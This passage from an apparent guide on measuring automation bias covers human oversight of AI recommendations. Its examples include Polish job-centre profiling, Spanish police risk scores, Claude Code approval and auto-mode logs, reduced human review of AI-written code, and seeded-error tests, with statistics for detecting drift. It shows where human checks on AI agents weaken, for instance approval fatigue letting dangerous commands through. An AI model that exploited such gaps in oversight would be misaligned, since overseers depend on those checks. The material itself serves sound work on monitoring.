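AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's evaluation, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% said the system should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to get the third profile, which reduced their chances of receiving help.

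These views suggest that agreement is a poor measure of trust. Staff who consider a tool useless can still follow it because changing the result takes time, requires permission or seems pointless. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that policy, the organisation of the job centres, professional norms and the technology itself all shaped how the Polish staff supervised the algorithm. Training individual counsellors to resist automation bias would have addressed only some of these factors.

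### Why one reading cannot show drift

A single agreement rate doesn't show how agreement has changed over time. Spain's 95% in 2014 could have risen from 80%, fallen from 99%, or stayed the same since officers started in 2007. Each history would suggest a different cause. A rise might mean that officers had come to trust the score or check it less, while a high rate from the first week would suggest that the rules or workload discouraged overrides.

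The two published figures, from 2014 and 2024, don't show a trend either. The 2024 figure may repeat the earlier study's result rather than come from a new count. Even if both are accurate, the rate could have risen and fallen in between, as it did among the radiologists who disagreed with the AI most. Changes at different risk levels could also cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose officers changed 50 scores in every 1,000 in both years, but raised 40 low scores in 2014 and ten in 2024. The overall rate would stay at 95%, but far fewer women with low scores would receive extra protection.

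Future figures may not be comparable with the old ones because the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, after questions about its effectiveness (The New York Times, *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025). If new questions or scoring brought the automatic scores closer to officers' own judgement, agreement would rise because the tool had improved. To distinguish this from a change in the officers, the police could score the same sample of cases with the old and new versions, then compare both sets of scores with assessments officers made before seeing either.

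## Approval logs and repeated surveys of users of AI assistants

The radiologists and police officers had to make a decision in every case, but people who use an AI coding assistant can often approve its work in advance. Its logs therefore also show whether they chose to review individual steps.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it asks permission before doing either. The user can approve or refuse each request, or turn on automatic approval for all of them. The user can also interrupt Claude Code while it works.

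Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared how often new and experienced users automatically approve Claude's actions and how often they interrupt it. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions that share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. A turn is the work Claude does before it stops and hands control back.

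### Watching more or checking less

Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each step, while experienced users let Claude work, watch it and step in when necessary. If so, experienced users are still checking Claude's work, but at a different point.

Experienced users may instead be checking less, and the rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out. Someone who approves each step can refuse a request or interrupt, but someone using automatic approval can only interrupt. Suppose that in 100 turns, a new user refuses 35 requests and interrupts five times. A year later, she uses automatic approval and interrupts nine times in 100 turns. Her interruption rate has nearly doubled, but her total objections have fallen from 40 to nine. She could still be supervising well, because one interruption can stop a mistaken approach that would have led to a dozen bad commands.

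The amount of work in each turn also affects how to interpret the interruption rate. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the median turn stayed at 45 seconds, while the very longest grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as beginners' turns, interrupting 9% of them means fewer interruptions per action than beginners make. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase in interruptions, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

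### Why experienced users may differ from new ones

Automatic approval could also become more common without anyone changing their habits. Suppose 1,000 people start using the assistant, and 200 choose automatic approval on the first day and keep it. If 30% of those 200 stay for 750 sessions but only 10% of the other 800 do, the remaining users are 60 who approve automatically and 80 who don't, so the share using automatic approval rises from 20% to 43%.

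The users who reached 750 sessions were unusual. The approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study. To reach 750 sessions before the study came out, these users must have averaged more than four a day, including weekends.

Default settings also matter. Anthropic describes the gradual rise as a "steady accumulation of trust", but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences as they got to know it. A programmer who always wanted automatic approval but took a month to find the setting looks the same in the data as one who took a month to trust Claude.

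Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans would by default start in a mode where an automated check, rather than the user, reviews Claude's actions. A log that spans that date could show a sharp fall in manual approvals even if no user's opinion of Claude had changed.

The Claude models also improved while users gained experience. Anthropic points out that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so better models could still be the main cause of a gradual trend.

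Anthropic could do this analysis because it can link a user's requests across Claude Code sessions. It also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers believe they can give Claude more freedom and still supervise it well. This conflict of interest doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but independent researchers would need access to the same records to test the company's explanation.

### What the 93% approval rate counts

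Another widely repeated figure is that users approve 93% of Claude Code's manual permission prompts. It comes from a single sentence in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article separate from the February study. Anthropic doesn't give the period, the number of users or a breakdown by how risky the commands were.

The 93% figure is a share of prompts, not of users, sessions or all of Claude's actions. It leaves out actions that run without a prompt because the user allowed them in advance. People who approve everything are probably the most likely to turn prompts off, which removes their approvals from the count. The share of Claude's actions that go ahead unopposed is therefore probably higher than 93%.

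The 93% figure also doesn't mean that users approve those prompts without reading them. To interpret it, we would need to know the share of commands that a careful programmer would accept, which is the closest equivalent here to the independent match rate we would need for VioGén's 95%.

By August 2026, Anthropic put the approval rate at 97%. This is higher than the earlier figure, but the two don't establish a trend because Anthropic doesn't say whether they cover comparable users and commands.

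The August article also reports that agreement varies with what users are asked to approve. They reject 3% of requests for individual permissions, but 39% of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more. Users may also find more to object to in a plan. For example, a programmer might dislike the order of the steps but have no opinion about a command that lists files.

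### How harmless prompts can teach people to approve

Anthropic calls it *approval fatigue* when people see so many approval prompts that they stop paying close attention. Learned carelessness would explain it well, because approving a harmless command unread saves time and has no bad result. After hundreds of such prompts, a programmer may click "approve" before she has understood the command.

Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and a programmer sees 50 prompts a day. She will see a dangerous command about once every 20 working days. If she reads each prompt for six seconds, she will spend 100 minutes reading for each dangerous command. She may never see the benefit of this reading, especially if the dangerous commands she approves by mistake do no visible damage.

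Anthropic tested how often people catch a dangerous command in a permission prompt. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded error, and approving it did no harm. The testers knew that the researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring.

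Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, the programmer in the example would catch one dangerous command about every seven months.

This is much better evidence of unexamined approval than the 97% figure, because the researchers knew the right answer was to refuse. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. A programmer whose company's customer database is at risk might read more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% is also less certain than the low overall rate. Testers who had already dealt with 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the timing of the dangerous command at random. The company published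 the results to support its decision to replace most manual prompts with an automated check.

A fall within one session also differs from drift over months, because a programmer might be alert again each morning. Still, unlike most experiments on repeated advice, this one let people accept a request without forming an opinion about it.

Frequent prompts can also lead users to turn some or all of them off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. An approval rate calculated from the remaining prompts could stay level or fall while users reviewed less of Claude's work.

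### Code review when output doubles

Programmers also review finished code. A developer submits a change as a *pull request*, and colleagues usually look at it before someone merges it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

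Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
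| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI | about 19% | about 84% |

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell gradually by six points. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. A manager who followed only these two measures would have seen little sign that people were reviewing a smaller share of the code.

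By April 2026, there were 3,100 pull requests for every 1,000 in early 2025. If the percentages in the table apply to the same months, the number that people commented on rose from 390 to about 650, while the number without any human review rose ninefold, from 110 to about 990.

The merge rate can stay the same even when quality changes a lot. Suppose a reviewer gets 20 pull requests a month, four of which contain serious faults. She catches and rejects two of those and approves the rest, so 90% are merged. The next year she gets 40 a month. If eight are faulty and she still catches half, she rejects four and the merge rate stays at 90%. If 16 are faulty and she catches only a quarter, she also rejects four and the merge rate is the same, but 12 faulty changes are merged instead of four.

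The steady merge rate shows that the extra code was not piling up unmerged. Reverts are better evidence of quality because they happen after the merge. If reviewers had started approving much more obviously broken code, developers should have reverted more of it. He and colleagues therefore see evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it, and the study had no data on outages or on code that will be hard to maintain in two years.

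Human review may have declined for reasons other than complacency about AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as the others to get a human review. After the target was set, the AI-written ones also drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so management policy explains part of the decline.

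Workload probably explains another part. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while roughly doubling the number approved without comment. Someone with a fixed amount of time for careful reading would behave this way whether or not they trusted the AI more. Reviewers can also approve without comment because they read carefully and found nothing wrong.

Studies of other projects differ on how much review pull requests made with AI receive. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those written by people, although all five agents' work was merged faster. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated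 AI Research* (2026), which covered 224 organisations, found that AI-written pull requests were typically less likely to get a human review, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

### Surveys that found less willingness to delegate

Some repeated surveys show the opposite trend from the Claude Code logs. An abstract published by WRKdefined, a podcast network, describes a study that surveyed more than 1,000 Americans in six waves over ten months. Participants became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and disclose information to it. Their willingness fell most for personal tasks and stayed fairly stable for professional writing.

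The abstract doesn't name the study or give the size of the decline. Its description closely matches a survey by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), an unfinished draft, describes six waves of an American survey between September 2024 and July 2025. IWM's project page, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, lists willingness to delegate and disclose among the project's subjects. These documents describe the survey's design but not its results, so the evidence for the reported decline is a secondhand summary of what is probably the same study.

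Ehrhardt reports in *From Creepiness to Delegation* that the number of participants fell from 1,007 in the first wave to 434 in the last. If the reported decline is based on everyone who answered each wave, enthusiastic users dropping out could explain part of it. Comparing the same people over time would avoid that problem, although those who stayed might still differ from those who left. Henestrosa also notes that the sample consisted mainly of AI users and did not represent the American population.

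The survey in Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen?* measured what people wanted, which can differ from what they do. In the first wave, participants used a four-point scale to rate how much AI help they would prefer with eight writing tasks. Someone might prefer to write a condolence letter alone and still ask a chatbot for a draft when pressed for time.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) found a similar split between attitudes and reliance. Over more than a year, 114 people's average rating of their own dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. By contrast, the 222 students in *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* reported both using ChatGPT less and trusting it less in the second of two surveys.

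Public opposition to AI is also distinct from users' agreement with its recommendations. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports that the share of answers calling a use of AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.9% to 30.1% between two surveys. The uses included setting insurance premiums and detecting fake news. A claims handler could object to an insurer setting premiums by AI and still accept every recommendation from her own AI assistant.

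Users' willingness to delegate can fall while their agreement rate rises. Suppose a programmer gives an assistant ten tasks a week and accepts its work on eight. After some bad experiences, she gives it only the five tasks it does well, and accepts all five. She now delegates half as much, but her agreement rate has risen from 80% to 100%. A survey would record her growing reluctance, which an approval log would miss because it would show only that she agrees more often. If she stopped using the assistant, she would disappear from the log, but researchers could still survey her to find out why.

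## Measuring the trend from ordinary decision records

What staff say about how much they rely on an AI is only a rough guide to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on an AI more followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. So the claims office needs a record of each decision to measure agreement drift.

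### What the log should contain

| Field | What the office can do with it |
|---|---|
| AI's recommendation, as the handler saw it | Calculate agreement separately for approvals and refusals |
| Model version | Distinguish changes in the AI from changes in the staff |
| First decision, if the handler made one before seeing the recommendation | Calculate the independent match rate and switch fraction |
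| Final decision | Count overrides |
| Handler | Follow individuals and allow for staff turnover |
| Date the handler started using the AI, and claims handled with it since | Measure experience |
| Times of opening the file, seeing the recommendation and deciding | Look for hurried decisions |
| Case features, such as type of claim and amount | Allow for easier or harder claims |
| Later outcome, such as an appeal or audit | Find out which decisions were right |

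The log should also record every change to the AI's inputs, since the Polish counsellors could alter a result by entering a different answer. For each outcome, it should record whether the person who settled the claim had seen the AI's recommendation. Otherwise the office may score the AI against outcomes that its own advice influenced.

Each handler needs one permanent identifier. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had to match radiologists' names across several databases and found 889 combinations of names and identifiers that belonged to 843 people. If a handler changes her surname and is logged as a new employee, her recorded experience restarts at zero.

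Decision times are less informative than they look. Radiologists took an average of 30 minutes to finish flagged cases when they moved the cursor over the AI's image, and 52 minutes when they didn't. But the median saving was only 1.4 minutes, so a few very long cases, perhaps reports that someone left open over lunch, account for most of the difference. The office should use medians and look more closely at very short times, since a handler who approves a 40-page file in eight seconds can't have read it.

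### Correcting agreement for chance

Two people who mostly give the same answer will often agree even if neither looks at the case. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement rate and *p*ₑ the rate to expect by chance. Suppose the AI and the handler each refuse 10% of claims. If their decisions were unrelated, both would refuse 1% of claims and both would approve 81%, so they would agree on 82%. An actual rate of 92% is 10 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 0.56. If agreement rises to 96%, kappa rises to 0.78.

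Someone who always chooses the common answer has a kappa of zero, however often that answer matches the AI's. For example, a radiologist who never diagnosed a clot would have agreed with the hospital's AI on 89% of scans. The radiologists' actual decisions matched the AI's on 96.7% of scans, which gives a kappa of about 0.83.

The correction makes kappa fall as the two answers become less balanced, even if the agreement rate stays the same, as *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* explains. At 96% agreement, kappa is 0.92 if the AI and handler each refuse half of all claims, 0.78 if they refuse 10%, and 0.31 if they refuse 3%. A run of simple claims could therefore more than halve the office's kappa without changing its agreement rate. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* describes doctors' long-standing unhappiness with such results.

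Xie (2013) describes a second oddity, in which kappa is higher when the two sides differ in how often they give each answer. Suppose the handler and the AI agree to approve 70% of claims and refuse 10%, for 80% agreement overall. If the disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.38. If the AI recommends refusal in all of them, kappa rises to 0.41, although the handler and the AI now differ consistently about when to refuse. An office that tracks kappa should therefore show it next to the conditional agreement for approvals and for refusals.

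Kappa also can't show whether anyone checked the recommendations. A handler who copies every recommendation without checking it gets a perfect kappa of 1, because copying produces far more agreement than chance would.

If the log includes first decisions, the office can calculate kappa twice, for the handler's decisions before and after seeing the recommendation. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) call the difference between two such chance-corrected scores the *Influence Index*. They applied it to four studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. In two of these, doctors' final decisions matched the AI's at almost the same rate, 71% for knee scans and 72% for spine X-rays. The index was about zero for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The knee specialists mostly agreed with the AI already, or kept their own view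 when they didn't, while the X-ray doctors often changed their minds. The X-ray result is uncertain because it comes from seven doctors who looked at 12 images each.

### Separating experience from calendar time

Once the office has a year of records, it can use a regression, which estimates how agreement varies with one factor while holding the others constant. A suitable model would be

log odds of agreement = *h* + *v* + *b*₁ × experience + *b*₂ × calendar month + *b*₃ × difficulty + *b*₄ × workload

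where *h* is a constant for each handler, *v* is a constant for each model version, and experience is the number of months since the handler started using the AI. If *b*₁ is 0.05, each month of experience raises the odds of agreement by about 5%. A handler who starts at 90%, or nine matches for every override, would reach about 16 matches per override after a year, an agreement rate of 94%.

With a constant for each handler, the model compares people with their own earlier decisions, so the retirement of two sceptics won't appear as drift. The office should measure difficulty using facts that exist before anyone decides, such as the amount claimed or the number of documents. It should leave reading time out of the model, because if handlers agree more because they read less, holding reading time constant would remove the effect the office is trying to measure.

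The model can't separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time if everyone starts on the same day. Handlers who all start on 1 January have five months' experience in June and six in July. If agreement rises by one point a month, experience might account for the whole rise, or it might add three points a month while something else, such as a gradual change in the kinds of claims, takes away two. The records fit both explanations equally well, however many claims they cover.

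The same problem arises if the supplier releases a new model version to everybody on the first of each month. Keeping some handlers on the old version for a few weeks would give the office a comparison group.

A staggered rollout, in which handlers start at different times, helps with experience. Suppose half the handlers start in January and half in July.

| Agreement rate | July | December |
|---|---|---|
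| Handlers who started in January | 93% | 95.5% |
| Handlers who started in July | 90% | 92.5% |

In July, the first group has six months' more experience, and its rate of agreement with the AI is three points higher. If the groups were alike to begin with, experience adds half a point a month. That also accounts for the full 2.5-point rise in both groups by December, so none of the rise has to be attributed to the calendar date.

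But perhaps the January group were simply keener on the AI, and would always have agreed with it three points more often. Then the whole rise could be due to calendar time. The regression can't rule this out, because its constant for each handler allows for permanent differences like this one. *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021) proves that if everybody eventually starts, and the model has a constant for each person and each period, the data fit a steady trend in experience of any size, even with staggered start dates. A curve is easier to detect, because differences between people and months can't produce a jump in agreement in each person's first month that then levels off.

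Standard software may not warn the office about this. It may automatically drop one of the constants and report a trend whose slope depends on which one it dropped.

The office can avoid the problem by drawing lots for start dates. It can then assume that the two groups were alike on average and compare them in the same month, without a constant for each handler. *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption* (2018) shows that with random start dates, the usual before-and-after comparison estimates a weighted average of several effects of starting earlier or later. This average can therefore mix the jump when people first get the AI with any later drift, so the office should also look at each month of experience separately.

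Another solution is to leave some handlers without the AI. The office would run the AI on their claims without showing them the results, and record how often their decisions matched its recommendations. If that match rate also rose, the AI, the claims or the handlers' own judgement must have changed.

Real rollouts are seldom random. In the lung-clot study, the three largest sites, which account for 75% of all scans, started within about two months of each other, and the smaller sites followed over the next three years. Comparing early and late starters there also means comparing large and small sites.

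### Noticing a rise as it happens

A regression uses months of past data, whereas a *control chart* can alert the office to a change within weeks. The office plots its agreement rate each week and investigates when the rate crosses a limit it would rarely cross by chance.

Suppose agreement has long averaged 93% and the office handles 400 claims a week. Chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of √(0.93 × 0.07/400), or 1.28 percentage points. The usual upper limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 96.8%.

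If agreement rose to 96% and stayed there, only about one week in five would cross the limit, so the office would wait about five weeks on average for a signal. There is nearly a one-in-five chance that it would see no signal in the first eight weeks. Over those eight weeks, it would have decided 3,200 claims with little more than half the usual number of overrides.

A moving average detects a modest, lasting rise sooner because it combines data from several weeks. If the office chooses a weight of 0.2, each new value in an *exponentially weighted moving average* is 20% of this week's rate plus 80% of the previous average. Averaging removes much of the random variation, so the limit can be a third as far from the baseline, at about 94.3%. If agreement is 96% every week, the average rises from the 93% baseline to 93.6%, 94.1% and then 94.5%, crossing the limit in the third week.

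Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, calculated how long such charts take to signal. Both charts in this table would give a false alarm about once in 500 weeks.

| Lasting change, in standard deviations | Same change in this office | Average wait, plain chart | Average wait, moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% to 94.3% | 54.6 weeks | 10.5 weeks |
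| 1.5 | 93% to 94.9% | 17.9 weeks | 5.5 weeks |
| 2 | 93% to 95.6% | 7.3 weeks | 3.7 weeks |
| 2.5 | 93% to 96.2% | 3.6 weeks | 2.9 weeks |

The moving average is most useful for small changes, which the plain chart could miss for a year. These detection times are calculated for values that follow a bell curve with constant spread, so they are approximate when the agreement rate is close to 100%.

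Gradual drift takes longer to detect than a sudden rise. If agreement climbs by 0.1 percentage points each week, the moving average should cross its limit after about 17 weeks, when the true rate is 94.7%. The office needs to keep the 93% baseline fixed during that time. If it recalculates the baseline every quarter, each new baseline will include the recent rise, and the chart may never signal.

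Weekly rates usually vary more than the formula predicts, because claims arrive in batches and different handlers work different weeks. The office should measure the variation during a stable period. If the standard deviation is 2 points instead of 1.28, the rise to 96% is only 1.5 standard deviations, and even the moving average would need five or six weeks to detect it.

Separate charts for approvals and refusals can be more sensitive than one overall chart, even though each covers fewer claims. In the neighbouring office from the earlier example, overall agreement rose from 97% to 98%, and agreement with refusals rose from 80% to 90%. With 1,000 claims a month, the overall rise is about 1.9 standard deviations. The rise in agreement with refusals is 2.5 standard deviations, based on only 100 claims a month.

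### Measures of appropriate reliance

A signal on the chart shows that agreement has changed, but not whether decisions have improved. To find that out, the office needs a first decision and a correct answer for each claim. Researchers usually collect first decisions (20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed did), but most offices don't.

With these two pieces of information, the office can calculate two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes. Among cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the person switched to the correct answer. Among cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person kept the correct answer.

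The handler from the earlier examples has 1,000 claims. She and the AI initially disagree on 100 of them, and she is wrong in 44 of these and right in 56. In another 24 claims, both make the same mistake. The table shows invented figures for January and two possible sets of figures for December.

| | Switched to the right answer (of 44) | Kept the right answer (of 56) | Agreement rate | Wrong final decisions |
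|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 9 (20%) | 45 (80%) | 92% | 7.0% |
| December, if she gives way more often | 18 (41%) | 34 (61%) | 94% | 7.2% |
| December, if she has learned when to give way | 36 (82%) | 52 (93%) | 94% | 3.6% |

In both Decembers, agreement rises by two points and she switches in 40 of the 100 disagreements, which gives the same switch fraction. In the first, relative AI reliance rises, relative self-reliance falls, and she makes slightly more mistakes than in January. In the second, both reliance measures rise and her mistakes fall by almost half.

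Experiments have produced results like those from the first December. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. A single combined score could have hidden one of these effects.

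A combined score can also rise when people haven't become better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

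Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave out the 24 claims that both the handler and the AI got wrong, because she had no disagreement to resolve. An older approach counts every wrong recommendation she accepts as overreliance. In January, she accepted 35 of the AI's 80 wrong recommendations, or 44%. If we count only the cases in which she was right at first, she accepted 11 of 56, or 20%. Both figures are correct, so an office that compares itself with a published study needs to know which measure the study used.

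Reviewing only the disagreements also leaves shared errors undiscovered. RT, a magazine about respiratory care, reports another study of an AI that looks for lung clots, in which the AI agreed with radiologists on 97.8% of more than 32,000 scans. According to DOTmed, a trade news site, specialists reviewed all the others and sided with the radiologist in 88.7% of them. That review is good evidence about the disagreements, but it would not find a clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed, because that scan would count as an agreement. The office should therefore also audit a random sample of the claims on which the handler and the AI agreed.

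Such audits need to be large. Even in an audit of 1,000 claims, the 80% in the January row comes from only 56 claims, so its margin of error is about ten points either way. Campagner and colleagues object to relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance partly for this reason, and propose a broader score, adjusted for chance. When the doctor and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate reliance only if the doctor becomes more confident. In the spine X-ray study, the odds of a wrong diagnosis halved after doctors saw the AI's answer, yet the adjusted score was −0.22, apparently worse than chance. This may be partly because doctors who were already certain and correct could not become more confident. An office would do better to start with the separate counts and the share of final decisions that were right.

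For amounts of money, the office can use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people move their answer towards the AI's. If a handler first estimates a repair at $1,000, the AI suggests $1,400, and she settles on $1,300, she has moved three quarters of the way, so the weight is 0.75. Like the switch fraction, it doesn't measure whether she should have moved.

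### Why a fixed target for overrides backfires

An office worried about a high agreement rate might require a minimum number of overrides. US prisons have a guideline of this kind. Staff score each prisoner to choose a security level, and can then change the result using their professional judgement. *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, from the US National Institute of Corrections, advises that staff make these discretionary overrides for 5 to 15 percent of prisoners.

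A range like this can be a useful prompt to examine the tool. It becomes harmful if managers apply it to individual staff, because staff can meet it without checking anything. If a handler has found good reasons to override the AI on 30 of 1,000 claims but needs 50 overrides, she can pick another 20 claims at random. If the AI is right 92% of the time, she would overturn about 18 correct recommendations to fix about two wrong ones. More likely, she would choose claims where an override does little harm, such as changing a payment by $5. Either way, her recorded override rate would reach the required 5%.

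The earlier rule for when an override is in her personal interest explains the temptation. If each override towards the target is worth *r* to her, she overrides when

*q* > (*B*ₒ + *t* − *r*)/(*B*ₒ + *B*ₐ)

where *q* is her confidence that the AI is wrong and the other symbols are the personal costs defined earlier. With equal blame for both mistakes and no extra work, her threshold without a target was 50%. If an override is worth as much to her as avoiding the blame for one mistake, the threshold falls to zero, and she gains by overriding even recommendations that are almost certainly right.

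No fixed range of override rates suits an AI whose accuracy changes. If the AI improves until it errs in only 2% of claims, a handler who overrides 5% to meet a minimum must be wrong in at least three of every five overrides, even if she catches every error. If the AI's error rate instead doubles from 8% to 16%, a handler who checks every claim would override about 15.2%. To stay under a 15% ceiling, she would have to accept some claims she would otherwise override, just when the AI is making more errors.

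The office could instead ask an independent assessor to review a random sample of each handler's overrides and accepted recommendations, and judge the handler by how many of each were right. A token override would then count against her, as would accepting a wrong recommendation she should have caught.

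## Testing whether people still check

An independent review can show which final decisions were wrong, but not what the handler would have decided without the AI or, when the AI was right, whether she would have noticed if it had been wrong. To find that out, the office has to change what handlers see in a small share of cases.

### Hiding the recommendation

For blind first readings, the software picks perhaps one in 20 claims at random and shows the AI's recommendation only after the handler has recorded a decision. These readings give the independent match rate and the switch fraction.

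An office with 3,000 claims a quarter would get 150 blind readings. If handlers match the AI in 85% of them, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so a full year's readings are a better guide than one quarter's. The main drawback is the extra work, which comes to about 38 hours a quarter if deciding a claim from scratch takes 15 minutes longer than reviewing a recommendation.

The main flaw is that the handler knows the recommendation is hidden. She has to read the file, so the test can't show whether she would have read it with the recommendation in view. She may also be reluctant to abandon an answer she has just recorded, which would make the switch fraction too low. The office can estimate the combined effect by comparing final agreement on the blind-first claims with agreement on the others. If handlers end up agreeing with the AI on 92% of the blind-first claims and 97%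 of the others, showing the recommendation first adds about five points of agreement. The software chose the blind-first claims at random, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

The office can also withhold the recommendation altogether on randomly chosen claims. If investigators later establish the right answers for claims with and without the AI's advice, the office can estimate how much that advice improves or harms final decisions.

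To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 91% to 93%, the office would need to investigate about 2,900 claims in each group to establish the right answers. People whose cases fall in the group without AI also lose any benefit of its advice, which is a serious objection if the AI is used to find blood clots. The comparison's main flaw is that years of using the AI may have changed how handlers decide without it. If they now search less carefully on their own, as Budzyń and colleagues suspect of the Polish doctors, the comparison will make the AI look more useful than it is.

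### Planting errors

A seeded error tests checking more directly, because the office knows the recommendation is wrong and the handler doesn't. The office takes a claim with a settled answer, replaces the AI's recommendation with a wrong one and adds the claim to the handler's normal queue. The *catch rate* is the share of seeded errors that handlers override.

The office must remove every seeded error before anyone acts on it. Closed claims with changed names and dates are safest because no claimant is waiting for an answer. With live claims, the software must hold back the payment and the letter until the handler has seen the real recommendation, and a fault in that step could deny someone money they are owed. The office also needs to keep seeded claims out of its agreement rate and out of its training data, since the AI could learn the planted mistakes that handlers accepted.

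Seeded errors should resemble the AI's real ones, which audits can find. The office should also test handlers on some correct recommendations, because someone who overrode everything would catch every seeded error. Staff have to prepare believable cases, and handlers spend time on test claims instead of real ones. The main flaw is that handlers may learn to spot the tests. If the planted claims all have an old policy number format, a handler could check those carefully and accept the AI's recommendations on the rest without checking.

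### Sessions without the AI

Once a quarter, handlers could decide a set of closed claims with the AI switched off. Because the office already knows the right answers, it can measure how well handlers decide without the AI. If the sets are equally difficult, it can also compare one quarter with the next. If 20 handlers each decide 30 claims at 20 minutes a claim, the sessions take 200 hours of staff time.

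The main flaw is that people may try harder in a test than at work. A good score shows that a handler can still judge a claim, but not that she does so when she is busy at work. The sessions also give her practice, so they may slow the loss of skill they are supposed to measure.

This test is most informative when compared with the catch rate. If handlers recognise inflated repair estimates in the sessions but accept them in their daily queue, they still have the skill but are not using it.

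### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used planted errors. *Threat image projection* (TIP) adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When a security officer reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a projected image. If it was, the officer examines the bag again without the image. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the principle is older than airport screening, since Broadbent discussed it for radar operators and industrial inspectors in 1964.

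In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million tests taken by 728 security officers at a European airport over four years. The tests added a false threat to the X-ray images of about 3% of bags. The officers had no AI recommendation to accept, so the results concern attention to rare threats rather than reliance on AI, but they are still a useful guide to what happens when an organisation plants errors for years.

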